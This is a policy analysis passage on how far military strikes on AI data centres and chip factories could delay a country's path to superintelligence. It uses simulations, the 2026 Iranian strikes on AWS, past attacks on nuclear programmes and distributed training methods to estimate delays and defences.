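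### Small, combined and continuing attacks

The simulation's minimal attacks hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute has very little effect on when it reaches the target, as the formula explains. Attacking the supply chain alone produces a peak delay almost ten times as long. Most of the compute a country will have in a few years does not exist yet, so an attacker can deny the country far more compute by stopping chip production than by destroying existing data centres.

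Supply attacks have the opposite weakness, since they don't affect the chips a developer already owns. In the same illustration, if an attack removes 90% of new supply, the country has 0.9 + 0.1 × 3^*t* units after *t* years.

| Time since the attack | Delay if 90% of existing chips are lost | Delay if 90% of new supply is lost | Delay if both are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | None | 25 months |
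| 6 months | 8 months | 5 months | 25 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| 2 years | 5 weeks | 18 months | 25 months |
| 3 years | 11 days | 22 months | 25 months |

An attack on factories must therefore come years before the moment it is meant to delay. But governments will become sure that superintelligence is near only when they see very powerful models, and by then the leading developer will have most of the chips it needs. If AI surpassed top experts by the end of 2027, which the AI Futures Project considers about as likely as not, the loss of factories at the end of 2026 would have had about a year to take effect.

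The medium scenario combines the two kinds of attack. The longest delay is not much greater than with a supply attack alone, but the attack remains effective much later in development. A country that has just lost its existing chips depends more on new ones, so losing the factories delays it even if it was close to the target.

In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of the new compute that comes online each month, while the chip factories are also out of action. If the factories lose 90% of their output and the attacker destroys 90% of the rest, only 1% of the planned new supply goes into use. The last few percentage points matter a great deal because research has diminishing returns to compute. By the square-root rule that Parrack's figures implied, a developer that loses half its chips works at 71% of its former speed, one that loses 90% works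 at 32%, and one that loses 99% works at 10%.

Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, so the upper end of the author's general range, five years, must apply to earlier attacks. Three years is still twice as long as the final stretch modelled in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), in which a laboratory at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

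The author conservatively estimates that there would be several dozen targets, counting both data centres and factories. Hitting that many places on the territory of another nuclear power would be extremely difficult and hard to present as a limited action. The simulation does not support the hope that a state could use insiders to quietly disable a handful of data centres, gain several years, and then negotiate.

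The author also thinks that the time gained by an attack would be of poor quality. If a government attacked to gain time to make AI safer, it would give its rival a reason to put AI research under military control and to concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. If it attacked because it feared being dominated, it would show the likely winner that it was dangerous. An agreed pause would avoid these effects, but *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that installed compute keeps growing during a pause, so a laboratory reaches each later level of capability with more chips than it would have had otherwise. A single attack has the same drawback. In the illustration above, a country that loses 90% of its chips once has more than twice its original compute a year later.

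### Losing Taiwan's chip factories

Attacks on the chip supply look effective because the world's production of advanced AI chips depends heavily on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The author estimates that losing the leading chip and packaging factories would probably remove more than 90% of new AI compute for years, even if the makers of memory chips and lithography machines were unharmed. Losing only the main Taiwanese and Chinese manufacturers would be enough to delay the whole supply.

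Building new factories to replace them would be slow, because a chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and shortages sometimes delay important components. TSMC's new plants abroad would reduce the loss, but new owners or new sites could not quickly reproduce what its Taiwanese factories do now. In the illustration, a three-year supply loss would leave a country 22 months behind. Its data centres would keep running in the meantime, which is one reason a government might underestimate how serious the loss of factories was.

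A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would probably stop chip exports even if China's motive had nothing to do with AI, and AI could itself become the motive. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a series of war games in which players act as governments and companies developing advanced AI. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and seized the chip factories. This set American and other Western AI companies back significantly, and China sometimes gained compute if it managed to restart production. The games show what informed players thought plausible, but they are not evidence of how long a real setback would last.

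China would lose chips too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, around a third of the country's total compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Taiwanese factories made nearly all of those chips and most of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

If Taiwan's factories stopped and China's did not, the American lead would stop growing but would not vanish. When ChinaTalk made its count, the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents (70% of 20 million) and China had 2.8 million. Huawei will make 880,000 in 2026, and at that rate China would need more than a decade to close the gap. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese production, China could catch up around the end of the decade. A short interruption would therefore hurt American companies without helping Chinese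 ones much, but one that lasted as long as it takes to build new factories might put China ahead.

### Pooling the surviving chips

A country under attack can also change who uses its chips. In the simulation, the government can take 90% of the surviving compute, and of any built later, and give it to the leading developer, which then uses all of it for research. Before the attack, that developer used 63% of its compute for research and the rest to serve customers.

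Suppose the leading laboratory has 25% of national compute. Its research uses 63% of that, or 15.75% of the national total. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's chips. Without pooling, the laboratory's research would have 1.575% of the original total. If the government pools nine-tenths of the surviving compute for the project, the project would have 9% of the original total, about 43% less than the laboratory's research used before the attack. If the attack destroyed less than 82.5% of the country's chips, the project would have more compute than before, because nine-tenths of the remaining 17.5% is 15.75%.

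Pooling has an even larger effect over time. In the earlier illustration, a continuing loss of 90% put a country 2.1 years behind. A pooled project would have 9 ÷ 15.75, or 57%, of the research compute it would have had without an attack or pooling, and would be only about six months behind. If the attacker hits only the factories, all the existing chips survive and pooling gives the leading laboratory most of them. With the same numbers, the laboratory would have more research compute than on its original schedule for over two years. The author calls such attacks involuntary industrial policy, and suggests that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could backfire in this way if it frightened Washington into pooling American chips.

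How much a country gains depends on how scattered its chips were among companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single company may own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. The AI Futures Project put China's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, so DeepSeek's 1% of the world total was around 7% of China's.

| Leading laboratory's share of national compute | Used for research before the attack | Available after a 90% loss and pooling | Change |
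|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.4% | 9% | Doubles |
| 25% | 15.75% | 9% | Falls by 43% |
| 40% | 25.2% | 9% | Falls by 64% |

China would therefore gain more from pooling its compute than the United States would, relative to what its leading laboratory has now. Both countries have plenty to pool, since Epoch AI finds that frontier laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute.

These calculations assume that the government pools its chips only after the attack, which is the most doubtful part of the argument. A government that believes superintelligence is near has good reason to pool them before any attack, and the author notes that the fears that lead to nationalisation also lead to strikes. If the government has already pooled its chips, it has no reserve left when the attack comes, and its project suffers the full tenfold loss, from 90% of the country's pre-attack compute to 9%.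 The rival would then be more vulnerable to attack, though also further ahead.

Pooling would also take time, because chips of different makes need different software. The chips are spread across many buildings, which suits separate experiments better than one large training run. Pooling them would also deprive companies, hospitals and government departments of most of the AI services they rely on, in the middle of a conflict. The simulation's figure of nine-tenths is best read as an upper limit on what a determined government might manage.

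### Why China would find it harder

The author considers a first strike by China almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more data centres than the United States would, with armed forces much less able to operate far from home. Attacking the American chip supply would also cut off China's own imports, both legal and smuggled. The United States would probably respond in kind, leaving China further behind than when it started.

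Even if nobody retaliated, China could lose the advantage gained by destroying American compute within a year. If the world's compute is 100 units, the United States has 70 and China has 14, so China would have to destroy 80% of American compute to reach parity. Suppose the world then added 200 units in a year, and the two countries received their recent shares of new chips, 78% and 10%. The United States would have 14 + 156 = 170 units and China 14 + 20 = 34, the same five-to-one ratio as before the attack.

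An American attack on China would cause a longer delay than a Chinese attack on the United States, because China replaces chips more slowly. In ChinaTalk's count, China held about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and rented another million, mostly in third countries. If China lost 90% of the chips it held, replacing them would take nearly two years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. The United States could replace 90% of its 14 million in eight or nine months from Nvidia's 2026 output, as long as it kept its usual share. Smuggling and output from other Chinese manufacturers would shorten China's recovery, so the delay would depend heavily on how well export controls worked after the attack.

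The American option is still not easy, because a strike on data centres inside China would leave chips rented abroad running. Washington can try to cut off access to those chips through regulation.

### How the results depend on the assumptions

The author assumes that the defender keeps racing despite the attack and builds as planned. Private investors might not, because few would want to pay for a data centre that a foreign government might destroy, and insurers would be equally reluctant to cover one. If new supply fell by half after a 90% loss, the country in the illustration would be 11 months behind after one year, instead of four months, and nearly nine months behind after two years, instead of five weeks. By then, the fall in investment would have caused most of the delay.

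As the author suggests, a government could step in, since a project valuable enough to attack would also be worth funding, but the sums would be large. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, three times what it spent in 2025. A state could probably find that much for one project in an emergency, but replacing a whole industry's investment would be much harder.

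Even with full investment, the speed of recovery depends on how fast compute was growing. Epoch AI expects the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026, faster than the simulation's baseline for the world. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which revises Dean's figures, projects that the world's growth will slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on lithography. The table shows how long a country would need to regain the compute it had just before a single 90% loss.

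| Yearly growth in compute | Time to regain the earlier level |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 7 months |
| 2.25-fold | 10 months |
| 1.25-fold | Almost 3 years |

An attack in the early 2030s could therefore do much more lasting damage than the same attack in 2027. Europe 2031 measures compute by electricity use, which leaves out efficiency gains, so the number of calculations per second would probably grow somewhat faster than it forecasts.

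The assumption about software matters more. The author expects an "intelligence explosion" so rapid that a shortage of chips cannot hold progress back for long. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model that rules this out. In that model, better methods come from experiments, which need compute. Progress is measured by the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a person. If compute grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast.

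Losing factories would be far more serious under that model. In the illustration, compute grows 1.2-fold instead of threefold in the first year after a 90% loss of new supply. If growth stayed that slow, AI would progress at about a sixth of its former speed (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.17), and a target two years away would be twelve years away. However, the evidence for the model is limited. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and finds the same roughly straight-line relation between the logarithms of training compute and task length in both. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it does not test whether better methods need ever more experiments, which is where the two forecasting models differ.

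Rapid self-improvement could also make an attack more harmful at first. AI researchers run on the chips, so a company that had handed most of its research to AI would lose much of its workforce along with its equipment, while human researchers could keep thinking without a data centre. The loss would matter most in the last year of development.

The simulation counts only lost compute, leaving out people killed or driven from their work and damage to buildings and power supplies. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) ranks power disruption, physical attacks and cyber attacks as the most acute threats to AI data centres, and warns that such attacks could also disrupt other critical infrastructure. If every new chip had to wait an extra six months for a working site, then after one year the country in the illustration would be 14 months behind instead of four.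 The simulated delays are too short because of these omissions, but only the record of real attacks can show by how much.

In the illustration, a 90% loss causes the same delay whether a country starts with 5% or 14% of the world's AI compute, because the delay from a given percentage loss depends on how fast the country's own stock grows. China's starting share does affect how long it would have taken to reach the target without an attack, and how many data centres an attacker would have to find. Estimates of that share vary widely. AI 2027 puts it at about 12%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at 11.5% measured by electricity, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Nick Corvino, who made ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads, calls it less precise than the count of chips behind the 14% figure.

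The assumed fall in China's share of the world's compute from 14% to 9% lengthens the delay, because it means China's compute grows more slowly than the world's. If the fall took two years and the world's compute grew 2.25-fold a year, China's would grow about 1.8-fold a year. China would then need 13 months to recover from a 90% loss, compared with ten months for a country that kept its share. If Chinese factories outperform the author's assumptions, as they have outperformed several earlier forecasts, China would recover sooner.

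## What past attacks on nuclear programmes and data centres achieved

Attacks on data centres had only been simulated until 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Most of the other evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which states have bombed or sabotaged several times since 1980. Some of those attacks ended a programme, others delayed it by a few months, and at least one seems to have led to the secret weapons programme it was meant to prevent.

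### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

A day after the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two facilities of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the UAE. Another drone exploded near a third facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes were part of Iran's retaliation against neighbouring states that host American bases. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

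AWS divides each region into "availability zones", which are separate data centres with their own power and cooling, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones, more than AWS had designed for. About 60 services, including rented computing, storage and databases, failed or ran badly, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Three large banks, the ride-hailing company Careem and several payment firms reported disruption.

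Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March that AWS already expected a "prolonged" recovery. On 30 April, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted, and AWS expected repairs there to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one specific UAE zone. It is still working on the other two UAE zones and will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

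Repeated attacks help explain the long outage in Bahrain. Around 1 April, missiles hit a telecoms site there that hosts AWS equipment (Kanchwala, 2026, *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services*). A second zone failed that month, taking the whole AWS region offline. In July, Iran said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but nobody could verify the claim at the time (Aaj News, 2026, *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*). The July attack had no visible effect on AWS's services because the customers had already left.

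AWS, a rich and experienced company, could not restore a region in six months while the war continued. The record doesn't show how long the repairs would have taken in peacetime. The simulation of attacks on compute left out damage to buildings, which is what kept this region closed.

### Insurance and investment

Insurers raised premiums and cut cover within weeks. A policy covering $100 million of damage from war and terrorism in the region had cost $250,000 a year, and by early April it cost $5 million (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). The most cover a developer could buy for a single data centre fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. Even the old maximum would have paid for less than a tenth of OpenAI's $32 billion site in Texas, so private insurance could not have fully covered a frontier data centre before the war either.

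Amazon reportedly gave customers about $150 million in credits, and its insurance did not cover the loss (Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*). The credits equal less than a thousandth of the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend on infrastructure and equipment in 2026.

The effect on the Gulf's plans to become an AI hub has been larger. The Next Web reported that Pure Data Centre Group had paused its investment decisions in the Middle East and that some other projects had slowed. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE, had signed no lease more than a year after the announcement. The war may not be the only reason for the delay.

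Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported in March that the strikes had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres, and that one fund manager saw more interest than expected in European sites. Amazon's share price rose after the attacks, partly because analysts expected businesses to pay for storage in more than one place. Investors seem to have become warier of the region without losing interest in the industry. If the United States or China had to abandon sites at home, its companies would find it harder to move elsewhere, especially Chinese companies that cannot freely buy American chips abroad.

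### Why a cloud region differs from a training site

An attack on a training site would cause less immediate disruption than the Gulf strikes did. A bank notices within seconds when its computers stop, and it may lose its records for good if it has no other copy. The developer of a frontier model can tolerate an interruption much better, because it saves the model at intervals during training and can resume from the last saved version if it keeps a copy elsewhere.

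AI chips would be harder to replace than the hardware lost in past attacks on data centres. AWS could move banking software to ordinary servers in Europe or Asia within days or weeks. A developer that lost a few hundred thousand linked AI chips would need to find as many elsewhere, and most of those would already be in use.

The Gulf sites also had some military importance. Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had struck the Bahrain facility to learn what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use AWS, and *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) cites reports that they used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments during the war. It is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of this work. Iran wanted to hurt an enemy it was already fighting, not to delay an AI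 project.

### Osirak, 1981

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer match in purpose, because the attackers wanted to stop a rival from acquiring a capability. A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Uranium is usually enriched in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. Israel's government said the reactor would have let Saddam Hussein make atomic bombs within a few years. Iraq never replaced it, and had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, later thanked the commander of the Israeli air force for making it easier.

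Historians with access to Iraqi sources are more sceptical about what the attack on Osirak achieved. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear work before the attack had lacked direction and that Iraq had no determined weapons programme. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French engineers and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam committed far more money and people to a secret programme and released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run it. The programme turned to uranium enrichment, which was slower and more difficult but easier to hide. It was badly managed, yet by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

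The raid therefore closed one route to a bomb and gave Iraq a strong reason to try another. It probably delayed a plutonium bomb, if Iraq would ever have built one at Osirak, but there is no good way to estimate by how long. Saddam might have started a serious programme anyway, since he was at war with Iran and already regarded Israel as an enemy. Iraq's defeat in 1991, after it invaded Kuwait, and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

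Iraq's secrecy kept most of its nuclear sites hidden from the American-led coalition. The coalition began its 1991 air campaign with only two nuclear sites on its target list, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), and United Nations inspectors later uncovered more than twenty. This was ten years after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which many people considered the most successful preventive strike in history.

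### Syria, 2007

Israel's next strike on a reactor was more successful. On 6 September 2007, Israel destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. American officials later identified it as a nearly finished plutonium reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

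Syria cleared the site, and no evidence has emerged that it built another reactor. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to avoid retaliating. The project depended on North Korea and was small enough for one strike to destroy its main facility. Syria's civil war, which began in 2011, makes it impossible to say whether Assad would eventually have tried again.

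The United States had considered attacking first, but President George W. Bush declined because the CIA was confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. Analysts had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel. A government could similarly be sure that a building was a large data centre but unsure what it was used for.

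### Stuxnet and later sabotage in Iran

The Stuxnet computer virus, which journalists and researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. In late 2009 and early 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. American officials later told the *New York Times* that the operation had set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years.

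Inspectors' records do not support so long a delay. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), judged the effect to be much smaller than officials had claimed, and argued that the need to stay hidden had limited the damage the attackers could do. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), suggested that the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed. The officials may have meant that Iran would otherwise have expanded faster. That would explain how output could rise despite a delay, but nobody can check it.

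Iran was already building Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, when Stuxnet struck, so the attack did not drive the programme underground. An explosion that cut power at Natanz in April 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, had a clearer effect on Iranian policy. Within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60% for the first time, close to the 90% or so that weapons designers prefer. Iran's leaders also wanted leverage in talks with the United States, so the sabotage may have determined the timing of this step more than the decision to take it.

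Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone*, write that the effects of cyberattacks, including Stuxnet, are often temporary and reversible. They note that Ukraine quickly repaired the damage from Russia's cyberattacks at the start of the 2022 invasion. They expect cyberattacks to have more lasting effects as AI lets attackers strike again before victims can recover. No past case tests that prediction, and AI may also speed up repairs.

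### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Israel also killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. The first estimates of the damage, collected by Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, ranged from months to many years:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| President Trump | Programme "obliterated" |
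| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |
| Pentagon, 2 July | One to two years |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early report | Perhaps a few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Enrichment could resume in months |

Estimates of how long the attacks set Iran back differ partly because they answer different questions. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* distinguishes the time needed to rebuild the whole programme from the time needed to make one weapon. Iran could need years to replace its enrichment plants and still be able to make a bomb sooner from uranium it had already enriched.

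Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to build a single nuclear weapon. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to a Reuters report carried in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The strikes therefore added about six months. The estimate was the same in May 2026, after two months of another war in which the United States had mostly attacked conventional forces. Few nuclear targets remained that it could easily destroy.

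The one-year estimate measures the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. The estimate was unchanged eleven months later, but Iran may not have been trying to build one during that time. Iranian officials say the country stopped enriching uranium because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and there is no public evidence that the programme has sped up.

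The delay was short mainly because the bombing left about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% unaccounted for, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA thinks about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that these tunnels seem to have survived and that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance.

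Inspectors now know much less about Iran's programme than before the attack. Iran passed a law halting cooperation with the IAEA and has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The agency had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The lack of inspections makes every estimate of the delay less certain, including the six-month one.

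### The decision not to attack China

The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy took the danger of a Chinese bomb very seriously. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

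State Department officials argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. They thought that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify a war, and that China could rebuild what it lost. They also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important sites. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed not to strike without provocation, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

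The doubts about intelligence were justified. American analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant they did not think was producing enough yet. An attack on the plutonium work might not have delayed the bomb.

Fear of an attack still led China to start moving much of its strategic industry to remote inland areas in 1964, and later to begin digging a plutonium plant into a mountain near Chongqing. American deliberations were only part of the cause, because China also feared the Soviet Union. China's weapons did not lead to the disaster some in Washington had predicted, though officials in 1964 could not have known that.

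### How the cases compare with AI

The cases differ most in how easily the victim could replace what it lost:

| Case | What the attack removed | Who had supplied it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Reactor | France | Never |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor | Built with North Korean help | None known |
| Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Iran | Within months |
| Iran, 2025 | Three enrichment plants | Mostly Iran | None confirmed by late 2026 |

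Iraq and Syria depended on foreign suppliers and could not get another reactor. Iran made its own centrifuges, so it soon replaced those it lost to Stuxnet. China gets AI chips both from abroad and from its own factories. If it lost a data centre full of smuggled Nvidia chips, its position would be closer to Iraq's. It could replace lost Huawei chips itself, though slowly. An attack would therefore do more lasting harm if export controls were already working.

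The loss of AI chips matters less as time passes, because they lose much of their relative value within a few years as better ones appear. The reactor that Iraq lost in 1981, by contrast, would have been almost as useful in 1986.

Knowledge survived every attack. Iraq's scientists moved to a different method, and Iran's had years of experience with centrifuges. David Albright, a former UN inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks Israel's killing of scientists has made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb.

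AI developers would probably keep more of their knowledge after an attack than nuclear programmes did. Much of the field's research is public, and thousands of people have the practical skills. A finished model is also a file. At one byte per parameter, Moonshot's K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. The nearest nuclear equivalent is Iran's enriched uranium, which took years to produce and outlasted the plants that made it. A surviving model would likewise let the victim start again from an advanced stage, and if the model could do research, it would also preserve some of the know-how.

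None of the bombed or sabotaged programmes belonged to a state with nuclear weapons. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate, and Assad chose not to. In 2025 Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving a warning, at an American base in Qatar. In 2026 it attacked data centres, airports and oil facilities across the Gulf and choked off the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's oil. Iran did this damage to a superpower and its allies without nuclear weapons, and the United States and China can each do far worse to the other. The nearest precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed rival's programme is from 1969, when Soviet officials hinted at striking China's nuclear sites five years after its first test, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

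Four attacks are too few to estimate an average delay or a probability of success. They are also not independent, since Israel carried out or took part in all of them, and Iran had decades to learn from Iraq's experience. Governments tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the record probably overstates how well attacks work. Even so, one well-documented case, Osirak, shows that a strike can destroy its target and still leave the attacker facing a more determined and better hidden programme.

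If China's AI data centres were attacked, the risk that China would hide its programme may matter more than the risk that it would speed up, since the leading companies are already building as fast as they can get chips. Analysts estimate Chinese compute from satellite images, customs records and company statements. After an attack, China would have strong reason to stop publishing figures and to disguise its new sites, as Iraq did. In Iran, the IAEA lost its access on the day the bombing started, and seventeen months later it was still asking where one of the plants was.

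## How far dispersal, hardening and better algorithms protect a programme

A government that fears an attack on its data centres can spread its chips over more sites, protect the buildings, or learn to manage with fewer chips. American companies have already started to spread out, mainly because few places can supply enough electricity for a frontier training run.

### How concentrated the chips are

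The largest AI data centre in the world had computing power equivalent to about 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Sites under construction should raise the maximum to about 3.7 million by the start of 2028. The capacity of the largest site and the world's total AI compute have both been doubling about every seven months, so the largest site's share of the total hasn't clearly been rising.

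The largest sites hold a small share of the world's AI compute. Another Epoch AI list puts the top five at 4.9 million H100-equivalents together, which is about a tenth of the world's stock if that stock roughly tripled during 2026 from 15 million. The same list puts Colossus 2 at almost 1.5 million, well above the 1.1 million in the comparison with Huawei. In September 2026, it took 86 sites to account for 44% of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI. Ownership is much more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

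China's chips are spread out too. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 130,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's records, or around 7% of the 1.8 million ChinaTalk counted inside the country. Huawei's Horinger site has between 4% and 5%. But a single project can depend on one place far more than a country does. Losing Colossus 2 would remove a few per cent of the United States' chips but a large part of SpaceX's.

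Companies build such large sites because chips exchange data constantly during training. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes frontier training as dependent on networks that move data quickly between chips. A single campus is also easier to manage and needs fewer permits, and it can run any future training method that requires more communication.

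Difficulty getting enough electricity gives American companies a reason to spread training across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that American utilities take more than 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for an AI company that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI expects companies to keep building the largest single sites they can, and to link several once a project needs more than about 10 gigawatts. China has less need to link sites to get enough power, because it has long-distance lines that can each carry over 10 gigawatts.

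### Training one model at several sites

The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism:

1. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and receives part of the next batch of data.
2. It works out how each of the model's parameters should change to fit that data better. These proposed changes are the gradients.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each site applies the average, so all the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

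The third step limits how far apart the sites can be. In Epoch AI's worked example, 23 sites in the eastern United States share 10 gigawatts and 4,800 kilometres of fibre. They train a model with 72 trillion parameters and finish a batch about every five seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange involves 72 × 10¹² × 16 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link that carries 6 × 10¹⁵ bits a second takes 0.19 seconds to send them, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel round the network. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, training would take less than 5% longer.

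Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost only $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that American companies could also use the large amount of idle fibre already in the ground. The actual cost may be higher. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says Microsoft alone has signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to connect its data centres. However, those links presumably carry much other traffic.

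Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed. Researchers get round the limit by synchronising less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains alone for many steps and then sends only the total change in its copy of the model. The sites average these changes and start again from the result. Exchanging changes every 500 steps reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of 500 and makes the model only slightly worse.

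The copies diverge between exchanges, however, and the loss grows with the number of sites. In experiments cited by Epoch AI, going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase caused the same proportional loss, a developer with 64 sites would need 2.25 times the compute (1.5 × 1.5) to train the same model. More recent results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with the chips divided into eight groups matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

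Sites can also send their updates at lower precision. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) reports simulations in which a 1,000-kilometre fibre carried three times as many updates when sites sent 5 bits per parameter instead of 16. Training also suffered little when a site missed 2% of the exchanges. These figures come from a tiny model, and nobody has measured how much precision a large language model needs late in training.

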